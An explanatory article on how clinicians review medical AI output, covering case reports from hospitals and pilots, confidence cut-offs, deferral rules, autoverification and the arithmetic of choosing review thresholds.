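# Human review of medical AI output: confidence cut-offs, escalation deadlines and emergency bypasses

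## What human review of medical AI output involves

In human review of medical AI output, a clinician checks what an AI system has produced about a patient, before or after it affects the patient's care. The output may be a score, a label on a scan, a draft text or a recommendation. The practice is often called "human in the loop". *Human in the loop artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Olawade, Plabon and colleagues, 2026) describes it as letting professionals validate, refine or override the system's recommendations at critical decision points. It is disputed whether this is an adequate safeguard, and Toro-Tobon (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, calls the approach flawed. Many systems send only some of their outputs to a person, so how well review works depends largely on which outputs are sent and how much time the person has.

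Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes how Adam Hart, a nurse at a hospital in Henderson, Nevada, was helping in the emergency department when an ambulance brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. While Hart listened to the crew's report, the hospital's AI system flagged her for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. (A flag is a mark or alert that prompts a clinician to look at a case.) The charge nurse, who supervises the shift, told Hart to take the woman to a room, check her vital signs and start intravenous fluids. Hart examined her and saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, so a large volume of fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead anyway because of the alert, and he refused. A physician who overheard the argument stepped in and changed the treatment.

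This is Hart's account, and the hospital would not comment on the case. The sepsis flag may have been right, since a patient with a failing kidney can also have sepsis. The danger came from the order for fluids. Under the hospital's protocol, a nurse was to give a large dose immediately after a sepsis flag, according to IBJ's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back*. The human check therefore came after the order, and it worked because one nurse was willing to refuse and a physician happened to be within earshot.

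### Four arrangements

The strictest form of review is approval before release, in which nothing the system produces takes effect until a clinician approves it. Utah has tried this in a pilot with Doctronic, a company whose chatbot renews existing prescriptions. The patient proves their identity, photographs the pill bottle and answers questions about side effects, other medicines and recent illness, and the system decides whether a renewal is appropriate. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), a physician reviews every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. The state later made this stricter, and each group of medications now needs its own 250 filled prescriptions before it can move to lighter review, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

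Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that in the first five months the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. The sample was small and the physicians were Doctronic's own. Even in a larger sample, a high agreement rate could result from either a good system or careless review, because a physician who signs everything after a glance agrees with the system 100% of the time.

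Under selective review, a clinician sees only the outputs that a routing rule selects. In its second phase, Doctronic's system may send a renewal straight to the pharmacy. A physician sees the case first only if there is a trigger such as conflicting information, signs of a medication problem, or complexity above a preset limit. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician. Sepsis alerts like the one in Henderson are also selective, since they notify staff only about the patients the software flags.

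The routing rule is adjustable, and people have reasons to adjust it. During the first phase, Doctronic's system escalated 28% of cases instead of renewing the prescription, and physicians judged 31% of those escalations overly cautious. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. The Utah office says its agreements leave a company nothing to gain by escalating less. That may be true of the contract terms, but each escalation still takes up a physician's time, which the product is largely meant to save.

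In a third arrangement, the clinician does the work and the AI checks it. Penda Health, which runs clinics in Kenya, built a tool called AI Consult into its electronic record system, where a language model looks for problems in the background during a visit. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes three possible results. A green tick means no concerns. A yellow bell means moderate concerns, which the clinician may choose to view. Red means a safety-critical issue and produces a pop-up that the clinician must view and acknowledge before continuing. Penda reasoned that interruptions are tolerable if they are usually warranted, so red is for cases where harm is likely or would be severe. Even after a red alert, the clinician decides whether to change the plan.

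Over three months in 2024, clinicians at Penda's 16 facilities used a language-model decision support system in 36,670 of 78,366 consultations, according to *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*. By September, they were using it in about 81% of consultations at one clinic and 41% at another.

The loosest arrangement is audit, in which outputs take effect and clinicians check a sample later. Doctronic's agreement moves to audit in stages. After the 250 patients with advance approval, physicians review all renewals for the next 1,000 patients, but only after the fact. From then on, they review 5–10% of renewals each month. Pharmacists still see every prescription, with a label showing that an AI system generated it.

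Suppose the system handles 1,000 renewals in a month and five of them are wrong. A random 10% sample has a 59% chance of containing none of the five, and a 5% sample has a 77% chance. Over several months, an audit would probably reveal that the system makes mistakes. This would help later patients but do little for those who had already taken the tablets. Utah has added a safeguard to a separate pilot in which an AI system diagnoses and treats mild acne. A severe adverse event pauses the automated route and returns every case to a physician.

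### How often a flag is right

Four quantities describe how well a flagging system performs. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the illness whom the system flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the illness whom it does not flag. Prevalence is the share of all patients who have the illness. Positive predictive value is the share of flags that are correct. Of the four, it matters most to the person answering the flags.

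If 2% of 10,000 patients are ill, a system with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% will flag 160 of the 200 ill patients. It will also wrongly flag 10%, or 980, of the 9,800 others.

| | Ill | Not ill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 160 | 980 | 1,140 |
| No flag | 40 | 8,820 | 8,860 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The positive predictive value is 160 divided by 1,140, or 14%. Six flags in seven are false, from a system whose headline figures sound respectable. In general form:

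positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The low figure comes mostly from the second term in the bracket. When an illness is rare, even a small error rate among healthy patients produces more false flags than true ones. On a ward where 10% of patients are ill, the same system gives 800 true flags and 900 false ones, so 47% are right. This is one reason why a single accuracy figure from a manufacturer is a poor guide to how the system will perform on a particular ward.

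If each flag takes ten minutes to check, the 1,140 flags take 190 hours of clinical time, about 163 of them spent on patients who do not have the illness. That can still be worthwhile. The University of Aberdeen's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent* reports that ordinary UK breast screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, misses about 20% of cancers, and that about one in five of the women recalled has cancer. Those figures describe human readers without AI, and they are not far better than those of the invented system above. The error rates a health service will accept depend on the harm done by missed cases and by false alarms, which can lead to invasive tests for recalled women.

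### Automation bias and alert fatigue

Automation bias is the tendency to follow incorrect automated output (an error of commission), or to miss a problem or fail to act on it because the system did not flag it (an error of omission). According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, researchers first described it in aviation and later documented it in clinical decision support. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* defines errors of commission narrowly, as following incorrect advice despite having clinical information that contradicts it. As an example of an error of omission, Limongi (2026), in *Deciding with the machine*, describes a novice who puts off reporting a patient's subtle decline because "the system did not flag anything".

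*MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating clinical decision support, treats omission as a separate mechanism, in which the clinician takes a missing alert or a low risk score as active reassurance. In the worked example, this is tempting because 8,820 of the 8,860 patients without a flag (99.5%) do not have the illness. But the system also fails to flag 40 of the 200 patients who do.

Alert fatigue means paying less attention to alerts after many have proved unhelpful. Limongi describes a ward nurse who receives a third sepsis alert in one night for patients she has examined and considers stable. After dozens of false alarms in the preceding weeks, she dismisses it by reflex. She trusts the system too little, which is the opposite of the novice's mistake.

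Alert fatigue and errors of omission can look alike afterwards because both end with an ill patient whom nobody treats. A hospital can tell them apart by checking the system's log, which shows a dismissed flag in cases of alert fatigue and no flag in cases of omission. The obvious remedies for one problem worsen the other. If the hospital requires a higher score before the system flags a patient, tired nurses get some relief from alerts, but more ill patients go unflagged, and novices find the absence of a flag reassuring.

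### Where review fails

Review can fail before a clinician is involved if the routing rule sends the wrong cases. The system never sends a reviewer the 40 ill patients without a flag, so the reviewer's skill can't help them. Doctronic's early results hint at how this might happen in practice. In about 3% of cases, neither physician found the renewal appropriate on the information the system had gathered. Physicians caught those cases because they were reviewing every case. Under selective review, any that triggered no escalation would go to the pharmacy before a physician saw them.

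A reviewer who receives the right case may still agree with an error. Automation bias is one cause, but a clinician can also go along with an output while sure it is wrong, and better training in spotting errors would not prevent that. Melissa Beebe, a nurse at UC Davis Health in California, had a patient with leukaemia whom an algorithm flagged for sepsis. Beebe believed the algorithm had failed to take the leukaemia into account. According to *Nurses vs. AI* in Becker's Hospital Review, she needed a physician's approval to override the flag and could face discipline if she turned out to be wrong. She drew the blood, at some risk of infection to the patient, and the sepsis test came back negative. UC Davis has said that its algorithms are meant as a starting point for assessment. Toro-Tobon describes a similar pressure to agree for a physician who sees a harmless thyroid cyst where the AI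 tool reports likely cancer. Accepting the output may lead to needless care, but overriding it means extra documentation and, if the tool was right, liability for a late diagnosis.

Reviewers may have too many cases to handle. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, estimates that about half the alerts from a central monitoring team are false, yet hospital policy requires bedside staff to evaluate each one, Scientific American reports. This is one nurse's impression, not a measurement. If it is accurate, the alerts are correct far more often than the 14% in the worked example, but Mitchell says they still pull nurses away from patients already known to be at high risk. The workload depends on the number of alerts and staff as well as the share of alerts that are false.

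A correct answer can also come too late. An escalation deadline is the time by which someone must answer a flagged case before a preset outcome, the time-out default, takes effect. A second Utah pilot, with the company Legion Health, lets a chatbot renew some psychiatric prescriptions. The system has to escalate signs of suicidal thinking, mania or severe side effects, and urgent reviews are supposed to reach a provider's queue within 24 business hours, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*. If a business day has eight hours, that is three working days, so a case flagged on a Friday afternoon could take until the following Wednesday to reach the queue, and a clinician may not read it until later.

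Finally, people may skip review altogether, sometimes for good reason. An emergency bypass lets an output or order take effect before the usual review, because waiting can be more dangerous than acting on an unchecked output. The sepsis protocol in Henderson came close to being one, since it called for immediate fluids based on a flag, for a woman whom Hart had not yet examined. Utah's regulators have so far kept emergency and acute care out of their pilots. A hospital emergency department cannot exclude such care, so it has to decide how much to allow before someone has looked at the patient.

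## How a system decides which cases a clinician sees

The simplest routing rules are lists that people write in advance. Others use the system's confidence score, which estimates how likely an output is to be right, or how likely disease is. The most complex rules use a second model to predict whether the AI or a clinician would do better on a particular case.

### Fixed rules in hospital laboratories

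Hospital laboratories routinely send out test results that no person has checked. An analyser measures the potassium in a blood sample, for example, and software compares the value with a list of rules. A result that passes every rule goes straight into the report. A result that breaks any of them waits for a laboratory specialist. Laboratories call this autoverification or autovalidation. Rimac, Vlašić Tanasković and colleagues (2025), in *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics*, give a standard set of rules for Croatian laboratories:

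| Rule | A specialist must look if |
|---|---|
| Patient details | age or sex is missing, or the patient is in an excluded group, such as newborns |
| Analyser messages | the machine reports a fault, a clot or too little sample |
| Interference | burst red cells, bilirubin or fat in the sample could distort the measurement |
| Release range | the value lies outside limits the laboratory has set for that test |
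| Critical value | the value calls for urgent medical attention |
| Delta check | the value differs too much from the patient's previous one |

The rule on critical values depends only on how serious the consequences could be. Even if a dangerously high potassium result is accurate, a specialist still has to check it and report it to the clinician at once.

The delta check is mainly meant to catch samples from the wrong patient or samples diluted by an intravenous drip. It works best for substances that vary little within one person compared with how much they vary between people. Rimac and colleagues divide within-person variation by between-person variation and prefer tests where this ratio is below 0.6. For creatinine, a marker of kidney function, the ratio is 0.27, so a swapped tube will often produce a visible jump. For potassium it is 0.74, so a swapped tube can easily give a result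 close to the patient's own.

One laboratory ran 57,488 thyroid test specimens through such a system in three months of 2022, and 75.2% passed, according to *Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles*. In an earlier trial run, two senior technologists rechecked 151 of the 4,540 specimens that had passed and found none that the system should have held. However, finding no errors among 151 specimens is compatible with an error rate of up to about 2%, or about 860 of the 43,224 specimens that passed later.

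The workload left for specialists depends on whether one counts tests or tubes. In *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time*, software released 71.1% of individual tests but only 21% of whole tubes. A tube usually serves several tests, and a specialist must handle it if any result breaks a rule. If each test passed independently 71.1% of the time, all five tests on a five-test tube would pass only 18% of the time.

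Nobody sees the results that pass, so laboratories have to test the rules. Accreditation standards require this before the rules are used, according to *Development and implementation of an LIS-based validation system for autoverification*, which describes a system with 25,487 rules that evaluates results 1.1 million times a day. In *Designing and validating an autoverification system of biochemical test results*, Ünlü Gül, Özcan and colleagues (2022) tested their rules on 720 test cases and then on about 3.2 million real results. Rimac and colleagues add that a laboratory releasing results in real time must be able to stop the process at any moment.

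Doctronic's prescription pilot in Utah also starts from fixed rules. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* bars the AI from handling controlled or addictive substances or changing a treatment plan. Even within those limits, the AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 refill requests made from January to September 2026, according to company data cited in Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). In the first five months, however, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless they are based on different definitions of a case.

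### Holding every output for a physician

A developer who doubts that checking outputs against any list will catch the dangerous ones can hold every output for a clinician to review. Google tried this with AMIE, a language-model system that interviews patients by text. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a version called g-AMIE, which takes a patient's history but may not give the patient a diagnosis or treatment advice.

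g-AMIE begins with broad questions about symptoms and history, then asks questions that test its candidate diagnoses, and finally gives the patient a summary to correct. A separate guardrail model screens each reply before the patient sees it and makes up to three attempts to rewrite any reply that contains individual advice. After the conversation, g-AMIE writes a structured note and a draft message with a diagnosis and next steps. A physician, who does not need to be present during the interview, reads these alongside the transcript, edits them, and either sends the message or arranges a follow-up consultation.

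Vedadi and colleagues tested the arrangement on 60 scripted scenarios with actors as patients. Early-career physicians and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants also took histories under the same ban on advice, for comparison. The overseeing physicians did not know who had conducted each interview. They accepted g-AMIE's message, sometimes after editing it, in 93.3% of scenarios, and reviewing a case took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. Raters found that g-AMIE kept to the ban in 90% of scenarios, compared with 72% for the early-career physicians. It is not always clear what counts as advice. In one consultation, g-AMIE suggested that a patient keep a more detailed log of blood pressure readings, which is arguably advice.

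The physicians thought that about 40% of the sections they read needed clinically significant changes. But independent evaluators compared the diagnoses before and after editing and found an improvement in about four of the 60 scenarios and a decline in 13. Vedadi and colleagues suspect that the physicians and evaluators had different purposes in mind, since some edits served billing or record-keeping, and that the usual scales for judging notes may not suit AI-written ones. The physicians did reliably correct the system's factual errors, which can affect the diagnosis. In one note, the system left out a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so rated gallbladder inflammation as less likely. On this evidence, physician approval was better at catching factual errors than at improving the diagnosis.

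Google's next study used real patients and no longer held the advice back. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) had 100 adults chat with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment at a Boston clinic. AMIE itself told them about possible diagnoses to discuss with their clinician. A physician watched every chat live and could stop it if there was a risk of harm, or if the patient was badly distressed or asked to stop. No chat had to be stopped, but the supervisors spoke up three times, once to correct AMIE for placing a past operation in the future. Even if up to about 3% of such chats needed stopping, a sample of 100 could still include none, and clinic staff had already screened out emergencies. The method also requires a physician to be present for each entire conversation.

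The study excluded pregnant patients and mental health complaints, but two of the 114 people who started a chat fell under those exclusions, because screening relied on the reason recorded for their visit, which was not what they wanted to talk about. The clinic sent each transcript to the treating clinician before the appointment, but in 16 of 60 survey responses (27%), clinicians said they had no chance to review it. Google announced a larger randomised study with the virtual-care company Included Health in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* (Schaekermann and Chen, February 2026). That study was still under way when Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* appeared later in the year.

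### Chow's reject rule

Reviewing every case is expensive, so many designs send clinicians only the cases the system is unsure about. Someone then has to set the confidence level below which a case goes to a clinician. Chow worked out a way to set this cut-off for pattern-recognition machines in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970).

Suppose that a wrong answer costs 1 and that passing a case to a person costs a smaller amount, c. Let p(k | x) be the probability that case x belongs to class k. The machine's best answer is the most probable class, and its chance of being wrong is 1 minus that probability. It should therefore pass on the case whenever

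1 − maxₖ p(k | x) > c

With two classes, and p as the probability of disease, the rule becomes:

- if p > 1 − c, report disease
- if p < c, report no disease
- if p lies between c and 1 − c, refer the case

At c = 0.2, the machine answers when the probability of disease is above 80% or below 20%, and a clinician reviews the rest. If c is 0.5 or more, referring a case is never better than letting the machine answer, because even a random guess has an expected loss of only 0.5. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that the machine doesn't need an exact probability. At c = 0.2, for example, it makes the same decision at 88% as at 96%.

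The same reasoning can account for the fact that a missed cancer usually does more harm than a false alarm. Let M be the loss from a miss, F the loss from a false alarm, and c the loss from referring a case to a clinician. If p is the probability of disease, answering "no disease" has an expected loss of p × M and answering "disease" has an expected loss of (1 − p) × F. The machine should then report no disease when p is below c/M, report disease when p is above 1 − c/F, and refer the cases in between. If c is 1, M is 50 and F is 4, the two limits are 2% and 75%, so reporting no disease requires 98% certainty, while reporting disease requires only 75%.

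Chow's rule depends on accurate probabilities. Suppose a system reports 90% confidence on a group of scans but is right on only 70% of them. At c = 0.2, it will refer none of these scans, although it should refer them all. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate cut-off for each class.

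### Selective prediction

Hospitals seldom have an agreed price for a referral. Selective prediction lets them set a target for errors or workload instead. Geifman and El-Yaniv, in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), describe a selective classifier as a pair of functions. The first, f, gives an answer. The second, g, equals 1 if the system releases that answer and 0 if it withholds it. Two quantities describe how the pair performs:

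coverage = E[g(x)]

selective risk = E[ℓ(f(x), y) × g(x)] ÷ E[g(x)]

Here E means the average over all cases, y is the true answer, and ℓ is the loss, which in the simplest version is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Coverage is the share of cases that the system answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases. If the system answers 600 of 1,000 scans and gets 12 of those wrong, coverage is 60% and selective risk is 2%.

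To set the cut-off, a developer takes cases with known answers, ranks them from the system's most confident to its least, and calculates the error rate as each case is added. This produces a risk–coverage curve, which shows the error rate (risk) for each share of cases the system handles itself (coverage). *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) explains that the developer can either fix the highest acceptable risk and cover as many cases as possible, or fix the coverage and accept the lowest risk available. A hospital worried about safety would start with the risk, while one with only enough radiologists for 400 scans a day might have to start with the coverage.

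*Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) reports that Geifman and El-Yaniv got the error down to 2% on ImageNet, a standard collection of everyday photographs, with a system that answered 60% of cases. That result used a lenient measure, which counts an answer as right if the correct label is among the system's top five guesses.

Selective risk leaves out the cases that go to people. In the example above, if clinicians misread 10% of the 400 withheld scans, they add 40 errors to the system's 12, and the overall error rate is 5.2%. The withheld scans are also likely to be the hard ones, so a clinician's average error rate on ordinary work is probably too low an estimate for them. Simulations usually assume that clinicians who see that the AI has withheld its answer will decide as they would without any AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025)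 tested this assumption on 259 clinicians in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* and found it to be wrong.

### Two cut-offs with clinicians in the middle

Many medical AI designs use two cut-offs on a single disease score. The system classifies cases below the lower cut-off as confidently normal and cases above the upper one as confidently suspicious. It gives clinicians no firm opinion on the cases in between. An AI system in German breast screening sorts mammograms this way.

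*Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) sets the two cut-offs from separate targets. The lower one is based on negative predictive value, the share of cases classed as normal that really are normal, and the upper one on positive predictive value. Both were set using images kept out of the final test, because cut-offs set on the test images would fit the quirks of those images and look better than they are.

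Suppose that 100 of 10,000 people screened have cancer:

| Score | People | With cancer | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the lower cut-off | 6,000 | 3 | 0.05% |
| Between the cut-offs | 3,900 | 47 | 1.2% |
| Above the upper cut-off | 100 | 50 | 50% |

If nobody reads the first group, radiologists have 4,000 scans to read and three people with cancer get a normal result. The number of missed cancers is easier to judge than the negative predictive value of 99.95%, which makes the system look better than it is. Because cancer is rare, calling all 10,000 people healthy would give a value of 99%.

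Systems with the same two cut-offs can be more or less cautious, depending on what they do with the scans in each group. A system might leave "confidently normal" scans unread, or have one radiologist read them instead of the usual two. It might move "confidently suspicious" scans to the front of the queue, or issue a warning if a radiologist calls one normal.

### Learning to defer

Chow's rule applies the same penalty to every referral, but a clinician may be excellent at spotting a fracture and poor at spotting something else. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) writes the penalty as c(x), which can vary by case. Learning to defer estimates this variation by training a second model, often called the rejector, on past cases to identify where the AI tends to be right and where clinicians do.

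Let h(x) be the AI's answer, m(x) the clinician's, y the truth and t the cost of the clinician's time. The notation 1[…] equals 1 if the statement inside the brackets is true and 0 if it isn't. The loss for one case is then

L = 1[AI keeps the case] × 1[h(x) ≠ y] + 1[case goes to clinician] × (1[m(x) ≠ y] + t)

In words, if the AI keeps the case, the system pays for the AI's mistakes. If the case goes to a clinician, the system pays for the clinician's mistakes and time. The average loss is lowest when the rejector defers exactly those cases where

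P(AI wrong | x) > P(clinician wrong | x) + t

If the right-hand side is the same for every case, this is Chow's rule again. Otherwise, the two rules can disagree about which scans to refer. If the AI has an 80% chance of reading a scan correctly and a clinician only 70%, Chow's rule with c = 0.1 would refer the scan, while a good rejector would leave it with the AI. If the AI is 95% likely to be right about another scan and a clinician 99.9%, the rejector would refer it despite the AI's confidence, provided the penalty for using the clinician's time is small enough.

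Google DeepMind's CoDoC, from 2023, is an early medical example. It uses the AI's score, the clinician's decision and the true diagnosis for each past case, but not the scan, to find the score ranges in which clinicians did better than the AI. New cases with scores in those ranges go to a clinician. On archived UK mammograms, CoDoC cut false positives by 25% compared with the usual reading process, without missing more cancers. Clinicians had read those mammograms before CoDoC existed, so the study didn't test how they would handle cases CoDoC sent them.

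*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) adds a third choice. The rejector can keep a case with the AI, send it to a human, or send it to a human together with the AI's opinion. Seeing an AI's opinion helps radiologists on some cases and hurts them on others, so the aim is to show it only where it helps.

Sun and colleagues ran their main test on Collab-CXR, a public set of 324 chest X-rays. Up to ten radiologists had read the images with and without AI assistance, and the test used the 14 findings for which the AI also gave an opinion. They left the AI unchanged and trained only the rejector, running the experiment on 20 random splits of the data. They then repeated the work on two larger collections, CheXpert and VinDr-CXR. The table gives the accuracy of each arrangement, with the best rejector in the last two columns.

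| Dataset | AI alone | Human alone | Human with AI guidance | Ordinary learning to defer | Three-way choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collab-CXR | 92.0% | 91.9% | 92.3% | 92.0% | 97.5% |
| CheXpert | 91.0% | 90.2% | 90.1% | 95.0% | 98.8% |
| VinDr-CXR | 93.3% | 94.0% | 93.9% | 95.3% | 96.9% |

On Collab-CXR, the three-way rejector reached 97.5% while deferring 38% of cases. Ordinary learning to defer, which has only two choices, did no better than leaving everything to the AI. Sun and colleagues suspect that the two-choice method overfitted, meaning it learned accidental patterns in a small dataset.

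A simple rejector also beat the one with the best theoretical credentials. The loss above jumps between whole values, which makes it hard to train on directly, so researchers replace it with a smoother substitute. The version that Sun and colleagues adapted is

L = 1[h(x) = y] × ℓ(r, x, 0) + Σⱼ (1 − cⱼ(x, y)) × ℓ(r, x, j)

Option 0 is the AI, option j is the jth expert, and cⱼ is the penalty for deferring to that expert. The term ℓ(r, x, j) grows as the rejector r becomes less likely to choose option j for case x. Training therefore moves the rejector towards the AI on cases where the AI is right, and towards an expert where the penalty for deferring to that expert is low. On Collab-CXR, this method reached 94.4% at best, while a small neural network that directly predicted whether each reader would be correct reached 97.5%.

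That small network did just as well when its only input was the name of the finding. It couldn't tell patients apart from that, so it could only learn a fixed choice for each of the 14 findings. Giving it the image made it worse. So the gain on this dataset seems to come mostly from assigning each finding to the reader that is better at it, which a hospital could do with a fixed rule.

The share of X-rays that still need a radiologist could be much higher than 38%, because the rejector decides about each of the 14 findings separately and a radiologist has to open the X-ray if even one goes to a human. Laboratory software similarly clears far fewer tubes than tests.

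The 97.5% warrants caution for other reasons too. Different radiologists had read different images, and Sun and colleagues pooled their readings as if they came from one expert. Accuracy also counts a missed fracture and a false alarm as equal mistakes. CheXpert and VinDr-CXR have readings by real people but none made with AI assistance, so for those datasets Sun and colleagues simulated both the AI and the guided human by flipping correct answers at random, at a different rate for each finding. Random flips don't reproduce the tendency of real readers' mistakes to cluster on difficult images.

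Sun and colleagues describe the study as the first to test learning to defer on real medical images with human readings. CoDoC had already used real clinicians' decisions, and *DeferredSeg* (April 2026) tested deferral on a different task, outlining structures in medical images. It sends clinicians only the uncertain regions of an image, so a clinician might correct one stretch of a boundary and leave the rest alone. In that study too, the clinicians had drawn their outlines beforehand.

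### Unfamiliar inputs

None of the confidence-based rules reliably catches cases unlike anything in the training data. A model that can answer only "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia" divides 100% between those two answers whatever image it receives. Given an X-ray of a knee, it may report "no pneumonia" with 97% confidence, and a confidence-based rule would treat the image as a normal chest X-ray. Systems therefore need a separate way to flag such cases for review, which researchers call out-of-distribution detection.

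The simplest method checks the input before anyone looks at the score. Laboratories do this when they hold results from newborns or clotted samples for review, whatever the measured value. An imaging system could similarly hold scans of children if its developers trained it on adults, or scans from a machine it has not been used with before. These checks are easy to understand but only catch the kinds of unusual cases that someone thought to list.

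A more general method uses the model's own probabilities. Hendrycks and Gimpel made the highest class probability the standard baseline in 2017, according to *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*. A low value can mean that the input is unfamiliar or the model is about to make a mistake. The method fails for the knee, where the highest probability is 97%. A confidence cut-off can also appear to work smoothly but fail to detect that the evidence for an answer is missing, according to the same paper.

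Conformal prediction lets a system give a set of possible labels, which may be empty. The developer takes cases with known diagnoses from the hospital where the system will run, measures how well the true label fits each one, and chooses a cut-off that, for example, 95% of the true labels meet. For a new patient, the system lists every label that meets the cut-off. One label is a clear answer, and several mean that the case is ambiguous. *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift* (2026) explains that an empty list can mean that none of the system's labels fits the patient. A hospital could send an ambiguous scan to the radiologist on duty and, when the list is empty, have someone check whether the scan shows the wrong body part or the file is damaged.

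The 95% guarantee holds only if new patients resemble those in the reference set. It lapses if the hospital buys a new scanner or starts treating a different population, and the system may then miss some of the unfamiliar cases it was meant to catch. Roy (2026), in *AI-Instigated Human Oversight*, proposes two separate checks, one on the model's uncertainty and one on whether its output makes sense in context, either of which can send a case to a person. Roy has so far published only the design and its mathematics, not results from patients.

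## How the cut-off is chosen

Under Chow's rule, an output goes to a clinician when its probability of error, p, exceeds the cost of a review relative to the harm of a missed error. If C is that cost, H is that harm and the reviewer always spots errors, review is worthwhile when

p × H > C, or equivalently p > C/H

The cut-off depends only on the ratio of C to H, so neither has to be measured on its own. Suppose a system has a 3% chance of being wrong about each of two outputs, a letter confirming an appointment and a dose of insulin. If a wrong letter is as bad as ten wasted reviews, the cut-off is 10% and the letter can go out unreviewed. If a wrong dose is as bad as 1,000 wasted reviews, the cut-off is 0.1% and someone should check the dose.

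A single cut-off is hard to defend for a system whose outputs have different consequences. A program that reads chest X-rays may need a much lower cut-off for a collapsed lung than for an old rib fracture.

If a reviewer catches only a share s of errors, the cut-off rises to C/(s × H). For a reviewer who catches half of them, the cut-off is twice what it would be for one who catches them all. A worse reviewer should therefore get fewer cases, because each review prevents less harm for the same time.

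### Three cut-offs compared

In a hypothetical example, an AI system produces 1,000 outputs a day, and 40 of them are wrong. The hospital is choosing between three cut-offs for the probability of error, and its reviewers make no mistakes. The last two columns add the number of reviews to the harm from missed errors, with that harm expressed as an equivalent number of reviews.

| Cut-off | Sent for review | Errors caught | Errors missed | Total cost if a missed error equals 10 reviews | Total cost if a missed error equals 100 reviews |
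|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100 | 20 | 20 | 300 | 2,100 |
| Middle | 300 | 32 | 8 | 380 | 1,100 |
| Low | 600 | 38 | 2 | 620 | 800 |

The high cut-off gives the lowest total loss at a harm ratio of 10, and the low cut-off does at a ratio of 100. Reviewing everything would give a total loss of 1,000 in both cases.

The choice of cut-off depends on how many errors the extra reviews find. Going from the high cut-off to the middle one takes 200 more reviews and catches 12 more errors, or about 17 reviews per error. Going from the middle to the low one takes 50 reviews per error. The middle cut-off is the best of the three if catching one more error is worth 17 to 50 extra reviews. The average error rate among reviewed outputs can mislead. At the low cut-off, 6.3% of all reviewed outputs are wrong, but only 2% of the 300 that would have been released at the middle cut-off are.

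Hospitals can do the same arithmetic for real warning scores. *Validation and performance of a geriatric early warning score (GEWS)* calculates that adding a second trigger on a 24-bed ward would detect about one more event every ten days but produce about 14 more alarms, 13 of them false.

### Net benefit and decision curves

Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, apply similar reasoning to disease scores. Their cut-off is

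t = harm of an unneeded intervention ÷ (harm of an unneeded intervention + benefit of a needed one)

One example is ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is cancerous. Severe illness or death is assumed to occur in 95% of women whose cancer goes undetected, 15% of those whose cancer is detected, and 5% of those who have surgery for a benign tumour. The benefit of needed surgery is then 95 − 15 = 80 percentage points, 16 times the 5-point harm of unneeded surgery, so the cut-off is 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%.

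Choosing the cut-off that gives the fewest wrong classifications makes sense only if a missed cancer and an unneeded operation are equally bad. In the dataset, that cut-off is 31%. Among 1,000 women with the same share of cancers as the dataset (41%), raising the cut-off from 6% to 31% would spare about 140 women an unneeded operation but miss about 41 more cancers.

Few people could state a harm ratio if asked, but many could say at what level of risk they would act. A man who would have a prostate biopsy at a 20% risk of cancer, but not below that, considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unneeded biopsy, because the odds at 20% are 1 to 4. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests*, use this link to calculate a model's net benefit:

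net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × pₜ/(1 − pₜ)

Here n is the number of patients, pₜ is the cut-off, and TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives at that cut-off. The final fraction converts false positives into the same units as true positives. Decision curve analysis repeats the calculation over a range of cut-offs and compares the model with treating everyone and with treating no one, which has a net benefit of zero.

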